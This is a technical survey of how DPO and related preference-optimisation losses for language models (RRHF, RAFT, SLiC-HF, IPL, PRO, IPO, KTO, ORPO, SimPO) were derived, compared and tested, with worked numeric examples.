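Ziegler and colleagues gave the formula for language models in their paper on fine-tuning GPT-2. Their style tasks used 24-token continuations from a vocabulary of 50,257, so computing $Z(x)$ exactly would mean summing over roughly $10^{113}$ possible texts. A program can calculate $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ for any one of them, which is enough to compare two texts. It isn't enough to write one, because a language model writes one token at a time, and the correct probability of the first token depends on the rewards of all the texts that could follow it.

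Ziegler's team used the formula to check how well PPO worked. They took a task with a known reward, sampled many continuations from the reference model and weighted them by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate the best possible average reward. PPO fell well short of that estimate after 2 million continuations, the number used in their main experiments, but further training closed most of the gap.

This check would have taken them too many samples for policies far from the reference model. In one of their experiments with human judgements, they aimed for a KL divergence of 10. A typical response from such a policy is about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, so sampling from the reference model would rarely produce one.

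### RLHF as Bayesian inference

Ziegler's paper gave neither a derivation nor a reference for the formula. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues point this out in a footnote to *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022), where they supply a proof. They attribute KL control to Todorov and Kappen, but describe the proof linking the objective to the divergence from $\pi^*$ as their own.

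A month earlier, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) had used the formula to reinterpret RLHF in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. In Bayesian inference, a person starts with prior probabilities, multiplies each by how well it explains new evidence, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The formula does the same, with the reference model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the multiplier. In the three-response example, a checker might pass C every time, B 37% of the time and A 14% of the time. Someone who knows only that a response from the reference model has passed should believe that it is A, B or C with probabilities of 18%, 29% and 53%, which are the new policy's probabilities. On this view, PPO performs variational inference: it searches among the distributions a model can represent for the one closest to the correct answer.

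This explains why the penalty belongs in the objective. Without it, the ideal policy would produce only the highest-scoring response, even with a perfect reward model, and the three authors argue that a language model should keep a range of good answers. The Bayesian view also separates two kinds of failure, choosing the wrong target and failing to reach it.

They went further and suggested that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for training language models. They argued that maximising reward without a KL term ruins the text, while methods that minimise a divergence work well without maximising reward. They concluded that the divergence must be responsible for RLHF's success. Their main example of such a method is Generative Distributional Control, which can, for instance, set the probability of any text containing a curse word to zero while keeping the relative probabilities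 of all other texts unchanged.

The practical evidence for that conclusion is weaker. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the Bayesian reading, but notes that an explicit penalty often has little effect beyond that of stopping training once the policy has moved a certain distance. At the same distance, the penalty can raise the reward model's score without raising true reward. PPO's limit on each update may also keep the policy close enough. The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion, and Ziegler's check found that an ordinary run can stop well short of that. Korbak, Perez and Buckley acknowledge that their view gives little help in choosing training settings. Their view also does not explain Anthropic's finding that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

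Once researchers thought of $\pi^*$ as a target, they could try other ways to reach it. PPO minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which mainly penalises the policy for writing text that is improbable under the target. Swapping the two distributions mainly penalises it for leaving out text that is probable under the target. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) compared four measures of the difference between the distributions, using models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. None was best on every task, though the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the two distributions symmetrically, often balanced meeting the target and keeping variety well. The paper appeared in February 2023, three months before DPO, and its method still required the model to generate text during training and a reward to score it.

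### Using the formula in reverse

| Work | Reference distribution | Use of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Todorov and Kappen, 2000s | Default behaviour | Simplify planning |
| Peters and colleagues, 2007 and 2010 | Current or previous policy | Weight actions for imitation |
| Ziebart and colleagues, 2008 | Flat | Infer rewards from demonstrations |
| Wirth and colleagues, 2016 | Previous policy | Improve a policy using a utility learned from comparisons |
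| Jaques and colleagues, 2016 | Fixed sequence model | Choose one token at a time |
| Peng and colleagues, 2019 | Mixture of past policies | Weight actions for imitation |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Fixed language model | Estimate the best possible reward |
| Go and colleagues, 2023 | Fixed language model | Define a target to match |
| Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | Fixed language model | Express the reward through the policy |

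Everyone in the table before Rafailov, except Ziebart's group, started with a reward or first learned one, then used the formula to find or assess a policy. Rafailov's team solved the formula for the reward and put the result into the Bradley–Terry model, where $Z(x)$ cancels. They could then fit the policy directly to people's comparisons. They also proved that, under mild assumptions, any reward function can take the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ after a shift that depends only on the prompt. In the example, subtracting 1.03 from each reward gives −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, which are the changes in log-probability.

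Later summaries can blur this distinction. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) call the closed-form solution the "key idea of DPO", whereas Rafailov's team described their key insight as using that solution to turn a loss on rewards into a loss on policies.

Even this reversal had a precedent in imitation learning, where Divyansh Garg and colleagues had replaced the reward with an expression based on $Q$, the expected total reward after an action. Hejna and Sadigh (2023) applied that idea to comparisons in robot control in *Inverse Preference Learning*, which came out of Stanford in May 2023, as DPO did. They call DPO concurrent work and show that their method reduces to DPO when the task consists of a single decision.

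## How alike were the direct preference objectives of early 2023?

Between January and June 2023, researchers posted seven papers on training a policy from preferences without a reward model, without PPO, or without either. DPO was the sixth. Most of the methods make preferred behaviour more probable relative to rejected behaviour, but they measure this differently, and several still rely on a trained model to decide which behaviour is better.

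### Distance instead of reward

The January paper came from robot control. An, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, doubted that a reward could be recovered reliably from comparisons, because a person may judge a clip by one part of it and ignore the rest. They measured instead how closely a policy's actions match the actions in each clip. At every step they took the distance between the clip's action and the one the policy would choose in the same situation, then averaged these distances over the clip. Training maximises

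$$s=\log\frac{e^{-d_w}}{e^{-d_w}+e^{-\lambda d_l}}$$

where $d_w$ is the policy's distance from the preferred clip, $d_l$ is its distance from the rejected one, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. If $\lambda$ were 1, this would be the Bradley–Terry model with negative distances as scores. Distances of 1 and 2 would then score the same as 6 and 7, so the policy could drift away from both clips without penalty. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the same drift lowers the score from −0.69 to −2.58.

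An and colleagues had only 100 to 500 human comparisons per task, but much more unlabelled behaviour. They trained a classifier to predict which of two clips a person would prefer, and used its predictions to label more pairs. They also penalised the classifier for predictions far from 50% when two clips overlapped almost completely, because such pairs should get a prediction near 50%.

On six simulated locomotion tasks, the method averaged 78.8 points. The better of two rivals that learned a reward from the same kind of data averaged 67.8, and the better of two that were given the true reward averaged 85.1. The method's strongest result was on a robotic hand with 24 degrees of freedom, where it scored 75.7 and the two methods with the true reward scored 43.3 and 52.6. The paper also includes a small test on a language model, in which human judges gave the method a win rate of 69.7% and PPO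 66.7%. That test appears in a revised version that cites DPO, so it doesn't show that the group had applied the method to language by January.

### Ranking or imitating sampled answers

RRHF, posted in April, scores each response by its average log-probability per token:

$$p_i=\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t\log\pi(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $y_i$, and the sum runs over its tokens, each predicted from the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss has two parts:

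$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{r_i<r_j}\max(0,\;p_i-p_j)\;-\;\log\pi(y_{\text{best}}\mid x)$$

The first part covers every pair in which response $i$ has a lower reward than response $j$. If the policy gives the worse response a higher $p$, the loss grows by the difference. The second part is ordinary imitation of the response with the highest reward.

Yuan and colleagues used six responses per prompt in their main experiments. Four came from Alpaca, the model they were about to train, and two from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A public reward model ranked them, so RRHF replaced PPO but kept the reward model. RRHF and PPO both started from Alpaca and used the same reward model in the human comparison mentioned earlier, which RRHF won by only 27 to 25 with 48 ties.

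The reward model's rankings mattered a great deal to RRHF's results. When the team trained Alpaca only on the two responses from Anthropic's data, its average reward was −1.31, down from −1.18 before preference training. Adding Alpaca's own answers, ranked by the reward model, raised the average to −1.02, close to the −0.95 average for the best available answer to each training prompt. The team concluded that RRHF teaches a model to answer in one attempt about as well as the best of several samples.

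RRHF needs no KL penalty as long as the responses are fixed before training. When Yuan's group sampled new responses from the policy during training, the reward rose to 0.34, but the model produced friendly, empty replies full of thanks. Adding a KL penalty restored sensible text, with a reward of −0.86, but required the reference model and tuning that the group had wanted to avoid.

The other April method did without the ranking loss. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, had the policy write $K$ answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward, and fine-tuned the policy on it:

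$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\pi(y^*\mid x),\qquad y^*=\arg\max_{y\in\{y_1,\dots,y_K\}} r(x,y)$$

RAFT fine-tunes the policy on selected answers, then repeats the process with the improved policy. It discards the rejected answers, so the policy never learns directly what to avoid. Meta later used much the same procedure for the first four versions of Llama 2-Chat.

With 32 answers per prompt, RAFT won 66 of 100 human comparisons against PPO, lost 14 and tied 20. Against PPO with half the KL penalty, it won 44, lost 32 and tied 24. PPO was at a disadvantage in both tests because Dong and colleagues trained the whole model with RAFT but only a small set of added weights with PPO, which otherwise ran out of memory on their eight GPUs.

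### A loss from summarisation

RRHF's ranking loss came from research on summarisation. Ordinary training raises the probability of one human-written summary, but doesn't teach a model which of two imperfect summaries is better. In *BRIO* (2022), Yixin Liu and three co-authors had a summariser generate several candidates, ranked them by their ROUGE overlap with a human-written summary, and trained the model to give better candidates a higher probability. They also required a larger probability gap between candidates further apart in the ranking. Yuan's group dropped this requirement because RRHF worked without it and tuning it took time. *BRIDO* (2025) keeps BRIO's contrastive loss but ranks candidates by their similarity to one another, to reduce invented facts.

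Yao Zhao and others at Google had published a similar method, SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration), in 2022. It too ranked candidates by their similarity to a human-written summary. In May 2023, Zhao and colleagues replaced that ranking with human preferences and called the result SLiC-HF:

$$\mathcal{L}=\max\big(0,\;\delta-\log\pi(y_w\mid x)+\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)\;-\;\lambda\log\pi(y_{\text{target}}\mid x)$$

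The first term is zero once the log-probability of the preferred summary $y_w$ exceeds that of the rejected summary $y_l$ by the margin $\delta$. Akrour's group had used the same margin penalty in 2011 to rank robot demonstrations, but with a weighted sum of features instead of the log-probability. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, trains the model to imitate either a human-written summary or the best of its own samples. This term keeps the model close to its starting point, as a KL penalty would, but doesn't require a second copy of the model in memory.

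The direct variant of SLiC-HF trains on OpenAI's published comparisons unchanged. The model's summaries kept getting longer during training, so the team used a separate ranking model to choose a checkpoint. In the main variant, a 770-million-parameter model generated eight summaries of each post, and the 11-billion-parameter ranking model compared them in a knockout tournament. The ranking model took two summaries as input and predicted the human choice 73.2% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a reward model of the same size that scored one summary at a time.

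Crowdworkers preferred the main SLiC-HF variant's summaries 66% of the time over those of OpenAI's PPO model, which has over 6 billion parameters. When the reward model replaced the ranking model, the figure was 56%, and the difference from PPO was not statistically significant. The 66% figure doesn't account for length. SLiC-HF summaries averaged 36.9 words and OpenAI's 33.0, and at similar lengths the two systems did about equally well. That is still a good result for such a small summariser, though the ranking model it learned from was larger than OpenAI's model.

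Both groups also tested whether using rejected answers improves on imitation alone. Without the ranking term, RRHF's reward fell from −1.03 to −1.14, most of the way back to Alpaca's reward before RRHF training. Zhao's team fine-tuned a summariser on the best of eight samples, essentially one round of RAFT, and compared its summaries with those from SLiC-HF, the supervised model and human writers. Judges picked SLiC-HF's summary 73% of the time and the best-of-eight model's 5%. SLiC-HF's summaries were about a third longer, but they also rated higher than the best-of-eight model's at similar lengths.

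### Eliminating the reward model with algebra

The other two May papers came from Stanford within days of each other, and neither method needs a trained judge. In Inverse Preference Learning (IPL), Hejna and Sadigh worked with $Q(s,a)$, the expected total reward after an action. Part of that total comes immediately and the rest comes later, so subtracting the later part leaves the immediate reward:

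$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big]$$

$V(s')$ is the value of the next state, and $\gamma$ discounts future rewards. If an action has a $Q$ of 5 and leads to a state worth 4, its immediate reward is 1 when there is no discount. They put these implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry model for clips $w$ (preferred) and $l$ (rejected):

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{t\in w} r_Q(s_t,a_t)-\sum_{t\in l} r_Q(s_t,a_t)\Big)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_Q^2\big]$$

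The last term penalises large rewards. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the preferences unchanged but raises $Q$, so without the penalty $Q$ could grow without limit. Removing this term lowered the score on one hopping task from 73.6 to 10.4.

IPL has no reward network but still uses reinforcement learning to improve the policy. On eight control tasks with human preferences, its scores average 79.2, compared with 83.7 for the paper's own system with a reward network. Most of that gap comes from one hopping task, and IPL's results vary less from run to run.

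DPO goes further because a language model's whole response can count as one action, with no later states to value. As the previous section showed, the reward can then be written as $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues substituted this for both rewards in the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\beta\log Z(x)\right)$$

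Both responses answer the same prompt, so they share the same $Z(x)$ and the two $\beta\log Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains involves only probabilities that a language model can compute. Replacing the ideal policy $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi$, and maximising the likelihood of people's choices gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

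This is the usual reward-model loss, except that the score of a response is now $\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, or how much more probable it has become since training began, on a logarithmic scale. The gradient of the loss shows how each pair changes the policy:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

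A training step moves against this gradient, which raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$ weights each pair. It is 0.95 when the rejected response scores 3 higher than the preferred one, 0.5 when they tie and 0.05 when the preferred response scores 3 higher, so training concentrates on the pairs that the policy still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the language model could degenerate. SLiC-HF's ranking term gives each pair full weight until it reaches the margin and none after that.

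### One pair under three losses

Suppose that training has reached this point on one pair:

| | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the policy | −20 | −18 |
| Log-probability under the reference model | −21 | −17.5 |
| Length | 10 tokens | 12 tokens |

The three losses, leaving out the imitation terms of SLiC-HF and RRHF, are:

| | Calculation | Loss | Order of the pair |
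|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.1 × (1 − (−0.5)) = 0.15, then −log σ(0.15) | 0.62 | Correct |
| SLiC-HF, margin 1 | 1 + 20 − 18 | 3 | Wrong |
| RRHF | (−18/12) − (−20/10) | 0.5 | Wrong |

The policy is still about seven times as likely to write the rejected response as the preferred one, so SLiC-HF counts the pair as wrong. DPO measures the change from the reference model, where the ratio was 33 to 1, and that change is in the right direction. RRHF also counts the pair as wrong, but only because of the responses' lengths. If the rejected response had the same total log-probability spread over 8 tokens, its average would be −2.25, below the preferred response's −2, and RRHF would count the pair as correct.

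DPO can nevertheless change the policy much more than the other two. SLiC-HF's ranking term has no effect once the preferred response is 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one, and RRHF's has none once the two averages are equal. DPO fits how often people choose each response. If they chose the preferred one 75% of the time, an exact fit would need a margin of 1.1 instead of 0.15, which would make that response about 1,800 times as probable as the other. A larger β would require a smaller change.

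### Tests of DPO

Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on a task with a known reward. A version of GPT-2 continued film reviews, and a classifier both supplied the preferences and measured how positive the results were. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO earned the highest reward at every level of KL divergence from the reference model. It even beat a version of PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. Since DPO and PPO have the same objective, this suggests PPO fell short of the best solution.

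The second test used OpenAI's Reddit comparisons and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%, with each method at its best temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. At higher temperatures, PPO lost much of its advantage over the untrained model, while DPO lost less. On news articles, which were not in either method's training data, the figures at temperature 0 were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

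People who compared the two chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose them 54% of the time when the prompt also asked which summary was more concise, but only 47% when it asked just for the better summary. The team used the prompt that mentioned conciseness for its main results because its win rates were generally closer to people's.

Rafailov's team had no working PPO model to compare against in the dialogue test. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia on Anthropic's data and tried a public PPO model trained on the same data, but could not find a prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia model. They used the best of 128 sampled answers as a rough stand-in for PPO. DPO did about as well or better, and it was the only computationally efficient method whose answers GPT-4 preferred to the ones people had chosen in the dataset. The evidence that DPO could match PPO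 therefore came mainly from film reviews and summaries, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Later studies compared the two methods on larger models.

### Longer rankings

In June, Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, extended the approach to rankings of any length. Their method, PRO, uses RRHF's average log-probability per token, $p_k$, for the response ranked $k$-th out of $n$:

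$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\log\frac{e^{p_k}}{\sum_{i=k}^{n}e^{p_i}}\;-\;\alpha\log\pi(y_1\mid x)$$

The first fraction is the probability of choosing the top response from the whole list. The next is the probability of choosing the second response from those that remain, and so on down the list. The last term, weighted by $\alpha$, trains the model to imitate the top response. For two responses, the sum reduces to the Bradley–Terry loss, which is 0.97 for the pair above, so PRO also counts that pair as wrongly ordered.

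Song and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on Anthropic's data with each method and scored the answers with a reward model that they had not used in training:

| Training data | RLHF | RRHF | DPO | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled pairs | 48.9 | 52.3 | 52.8 | 55.4 |
| Pairs plus a response from Alpaca | 57.3 | 55.4 | 59.3 | 58.7 |
| Pairs plus a response from ChatGPT | 58.7 | 63.1 | 64.1 | 68.0 |

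On the original pairs, supervised fine-tuning alone scored 48.8, so RLHF added almost nothing and was probably a weak baseline. PRO's lead over DPO was largest when ChatGPT supplied the third response. The team ranked the three responses with another trained reward model. Some of PRO's lead may come from imitation, since PRO trains the model to copy the top-ranked response, while DPO's loss has no such term.

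### Who built on whom

| Method | Posted | What the loss compares | Trained judge in the main tests | Main source of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | January | Distances from the policy's actions | Yes | Contrastive learning |
| RRHF | April | Log-probability per token | Yes | BRIO |
| RAFT | April | Nothing; it imitates the best answer | Yes | Best-of-n sampling |
| SLiC-HF | May | Total log-probability | Yes, except in the direct variant | SLiC |
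| IPL | May | Rewards implied by $Q$ | No | Control and imitation learning |
| DPO | May | Log-probability relative to the reference model | No | KL control |
| PRO | June | Log-probability per token | Only for added responses | Bradley–Terry loss |

RRHF and RAFT appeared in the same month, which left little time for copying. Each paper describes the other as contemporary, and RAFT also calls RRHF independent, though these remarks come from revised versions. Both methods started from best-of-n sampling, which OpenAI had used for WebGPT.

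SLiC-HF cites neither of them, although both had been public for about a month. Its loss was older than either paper, and five of its six authors had already worked on SLiC. Only the switch from similarity to human preference was new, and OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries had made that an obvious thing to try. A common background in summarisation best explains the resemblance between SLiC-HF and RRHF, since both papers discuss BRIO.

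The DPO paper cites none of the other six methods, nor BRIO or SLiC. Missing citations alone are weak evidence that DPO was developed independently, but the mathematics also suggests it. The ranking losses have no reference model and no link to the optimum of the RLHF objective, whereas DPO's loss is derived from that optimum. According to the paper's contribution notes, the team's early discussions covered weighted regression and reward models that score text token by token.

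IPL is the closest match to DPO and also the least independent of it. A KL-constrained version of IPL reduces to DPO for a single decision because there is no next-state value to subtract, so $Q$ equals the reward. Hejna and Sadigh call DPO concurrent in a version of their paper that cites work from October 2023, so they may have noticed the connection only after reading the DPO paper. IPL builds on imitation-learning research co-written by Stefano Ermon, one of DPO's supervisors, and Hejna had also published with Ermon. By October, Hejna and Sadigh had also written with Rafailov and Chelsea Finn, another DPO supervisor.

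An's method is the hardest to connect to the rest. It preceded DPO by four months, long enough for the Stanford group to have read it, but the two losses share little beyond the Bradley–Terry form. The revised version describes DPO and a paper by Yachen Kang and others as concurrent work. It also mentions an older method that learned a policy directly from preferences by using distances between trajectories, but required both trajectories to start in the same state. That description fits the 2012 work of Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli.

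PRO builds on earlier work. Song and colleagues cite DPO, RRHF and RAFT, and Fei Huang of Alibaba is an author of both RRHF and PRO. Song and colleagues were nevertheless surprised that their ranking formula resembled the Plackett–Luce model, the standard extension of Bradley–Terry to longer rankings. The appendix of the DPO paper had already derived a Plackett–Luce version of DPO.

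## What do the main DPO variants change, and do they improve on it?

Within about a year of DPO, four groups had each modified its loss function to fix a different problem. IPO reduces overfitting when preferences look unanimous, KTO removes the need for paired responses, ORPO removes the separate SFT stage and the reference model, and SimPO counters the bias toward longer responses. All four papers cite DPO and set out to improve on it, so none of the methods was invented independently of it. Each paper reports a gain over DPO, but most of the gains shrank or vanished when other researchers tuned all the methods equally.

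### Preferences that look unanimous

IPO, or Identity Preference Optimization, appeared on 18 October 2023, less than five months after DPO. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) starts from a weakness of the Bradley–Terry model. If everyone prefers response A to response B, the model can represent this only with an infinite gap between their scores. The best policy then never produces B, however large β is, so the KL penalty has no effect on that pair.

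Small samples of human judgements often look unanimous, even though people rarely all agree. If 80% of people prefer response A to response B, three labellers will all choose A about half the time, and a pair with only one label always looks unanimous. Azar's team at Google DeepMind thought that ordinary RLHF suffers less from this problem because, in practice, its reward model never fits the extreme reward gaps that unanimous labels imply. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses that protection.

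They traced the problem to what the objective rewards. RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the log-odds of winning a comparison. On that scale, raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 73% is worth the same as raising it from 99% to 99.6%. IPO maximises the chance itself, so the first improvement counts for about 23 percentage points and the second for less than one. The result is a squared loss on the DPO margin $h$, which measures how far the policy has moved towards the preferred response since training began:

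$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

DPO's loss for the same pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$. With β at 0.1, a pair that labellers always judge the same way gives these losses:

| Margin $h$ | DPO loss | IPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 25 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0 |
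| 10 | 0.31 | 25 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 2,025 |

DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training keeps pushing the margin up. When β is 0.1, IPO's loss is lowest at a margin of 5, where the probability ratio of the preferred response to the other is about 150 times what it was under the reference model. A larger margin raises the loss. If there are only two responses and the reference model gives each 50%, IPO ends with the preferred one at 62% when β is 1 and at 99.3% when β is 0.1, while DPO pushes it toward 100% for every β.

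Azar and colleagues tested this only on toy problems with three or four possible responses and no language model. DPO converged on whichever response had won all its comparisons, regardless of β, and gave zero probability to any response that had never won. IPO stayed closer to the reference policy as β increased. DPO's treatment of responses that never won matters more for language, because a dataset covers so few of the possible responses that many of those it includes will appear once and lose.

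IPO's fixed target has drawbacks of its own. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO controls only the gap between two responses, so both could become far less probable than under the reference model without changing the loss. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that the target can also be too small to correct the reference model's mistakes. In the pair used earlier to compare losses, the reference model was 33 times as likely to write the rejected response. With β at 0.1, reaching the target would make the preferred response 4.5 times as likely as the rejected one. With β at 0.2, the rejected response would still be 2.7 times as likely as the preferred one.

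### Learning from single judgements

Many products collect a thumbs up or thumbs down on a single answer, but DPO can't use these ratings without a second answer to the same prompt. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which came out in February 2024, eight to nine months after DPO, can train language models on single ratings. TAMER's trainers had earlier given the same kind of signal with two keys.

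Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took the shape of their loss from prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value uncertain outcomes. People judge an outcome by comparing it with a reference point, respond less and less to each further gain or loss, and mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. In KTO the outcome is DPO's log-ratio, $r=\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and the value of a response is

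$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r-z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is labelled good}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is labelled bad}\end{cases}$$

Training minimises the average of $\lambda_y-v(x,y)$, where $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ for responses labelled desirable and $\lambda_U$ for those labelled undesirable. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, and it replaces the missing second response. If the policy makes good responses more probable only by drifting away from the reference model in general, $z_0$ rises too and the loss hardly improves. Calculating $z_0$ exactly would be slow, so KTO estimates it by matching prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ both default to 1, so KTO by default has no loss aversion, the best-known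 part of prospect theory.

DPO concentrates on the pairs that the policy gets wrong, but KTO's curve is flat at both ends, so a good response that is very unlikely under the policy has little effect on training. This protects against mislabelled data, but Ethayarajh's team acknowledge that it may also prevent the model from learning from hard but correct examples.

KTO's developers compared it with DPO by splitting each preference pair into one good and one bad example. On models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO did as well as DPO or better, as judged by GPT-4. The largest gain was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A Mistral 7B model trained on UltraFeedback, the AI-rated data behind Zephyr, solved 40.0% of them after DPO and 53.5% after KTO. With only one response from each pair, and so half the data, KTO still reached 50.0%. Gains on tests of general knowledge and coding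 were less than one percentage point.

In another test, on OpenAssistant's data, KTO's answers beat the dataset's own 65.2% of the time, and DPO's did so 60.0% of the time. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly four points, so the difference could be chance. The stronger evidence for KTO's main purpose is that a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA trained with KTO still did better than with DPO after the team had discarded 90% of the good examples, leaving most bad ones unpaired. Ethayarajh and colleagues wrote that no single loss is always best.

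### One stage and no reference model

In March 2024, nine to ten months after DPO, *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) removed both the separate SFT stage and the reference model. Hong, Lee and Thorne first trained a small model by ordinary SFT on only the preferred responses in Anthropic's data. The probability of the rejected responses rose almost as fast as that of the preferred ones, because both are plausible replies in the same style and SFT does nothing to make the rejected ones less likely.

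Their remedy, Odds Ratio Preference Optimization, adds a mild penalty during SFT itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\log q(y_w)-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{q(y_w)/(1-q(y_w))}{q(y_l)/(1-q(y_l))}\right),\qquad q(y)=\pi(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

Here $q$ is the typical probability of one token in the response, and $q/(1-q)$ converts it to odds. The first term trains the model to imitate the preferred response, and the second is a penalty that grows as the rejected response's odds rise relative to the preferred one's. In the earlier pair, $q$ is 0.135 for the preferred response and 0.223 for the rejected one. The odds are 0.157 and 0.287, which gives a penalty of 1.04 before weighting by λ, compared with 0.69 for a tie. The imitation term keeps the model writing sensible text, so Hong and colleagues did not use a reference model.

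They trained Mistral 7B this way on UltraFeedback and compared it with Zephyr, which was trained with SFT and then DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a GPT-4 model, ORPO won 11.3% of the time and Zephyr 11.0%. On the original AlpacaEval, Zephyr led by 90.6% to 87.9%. A second ORPO model, trained on a cleaned version of the data, beat Zephyr on both, with 12.2% and 91.4%, but the better data may explain that. The results therefore show that ORPO can roughly match SFT followed by DPO with one fewer training stage, but not that it produces better models. Their own DPO baselines are weak evidence either way, since DPO on Llama 2 produced text too broken to evaluate.

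### Length and the mismatch with generation

As the earlier pair showed, DPO's reward can rank a pair correctly while the policy is still more likely to write the worse answer. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found that nearly half of the training pairs that DPO's reward ranked correctly were in the wrong order by average log-probability per token, which is close to what guides the model when it writes.

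Simple Preference Optimization, posted in May 2024, about a year after DPO, uses that average as the reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

The preferred response has to lead by the margin γ before the loss falls below the loss DPO gives a tie. With β at 2 and γ at 1, both in the range that Meng's team recommend, the earlier pair has a loss of 2.13, so SimPO trains strongly on a pair that DPO would barely change. Dividing by length matters because a longer response nearly always has a lower total log-probability. Without the division, training has to inflate the probability of long preferred responses to compensate, and the model trained this way learned to write long, repetitive text.

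Meng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, starting each from both an SFT model and the developer's own chat model. SimPO beat DPO in all four setups by 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length. In the setup with the largest gain, SimPO scored 21.5% and DPO 15.1%. Setting the margin γ to zero lowered SimPO's score to 16.8%, so most of that gain came from the margin. Dropping the reference model cut training time by about 20% and memory by about 10%, though DPO can save the memory too by calculating the reference probabilities separately. Dropping it also removes the explicit limit on how far the policy can move. They saw no collapse with careful settings but warned that one is possible.

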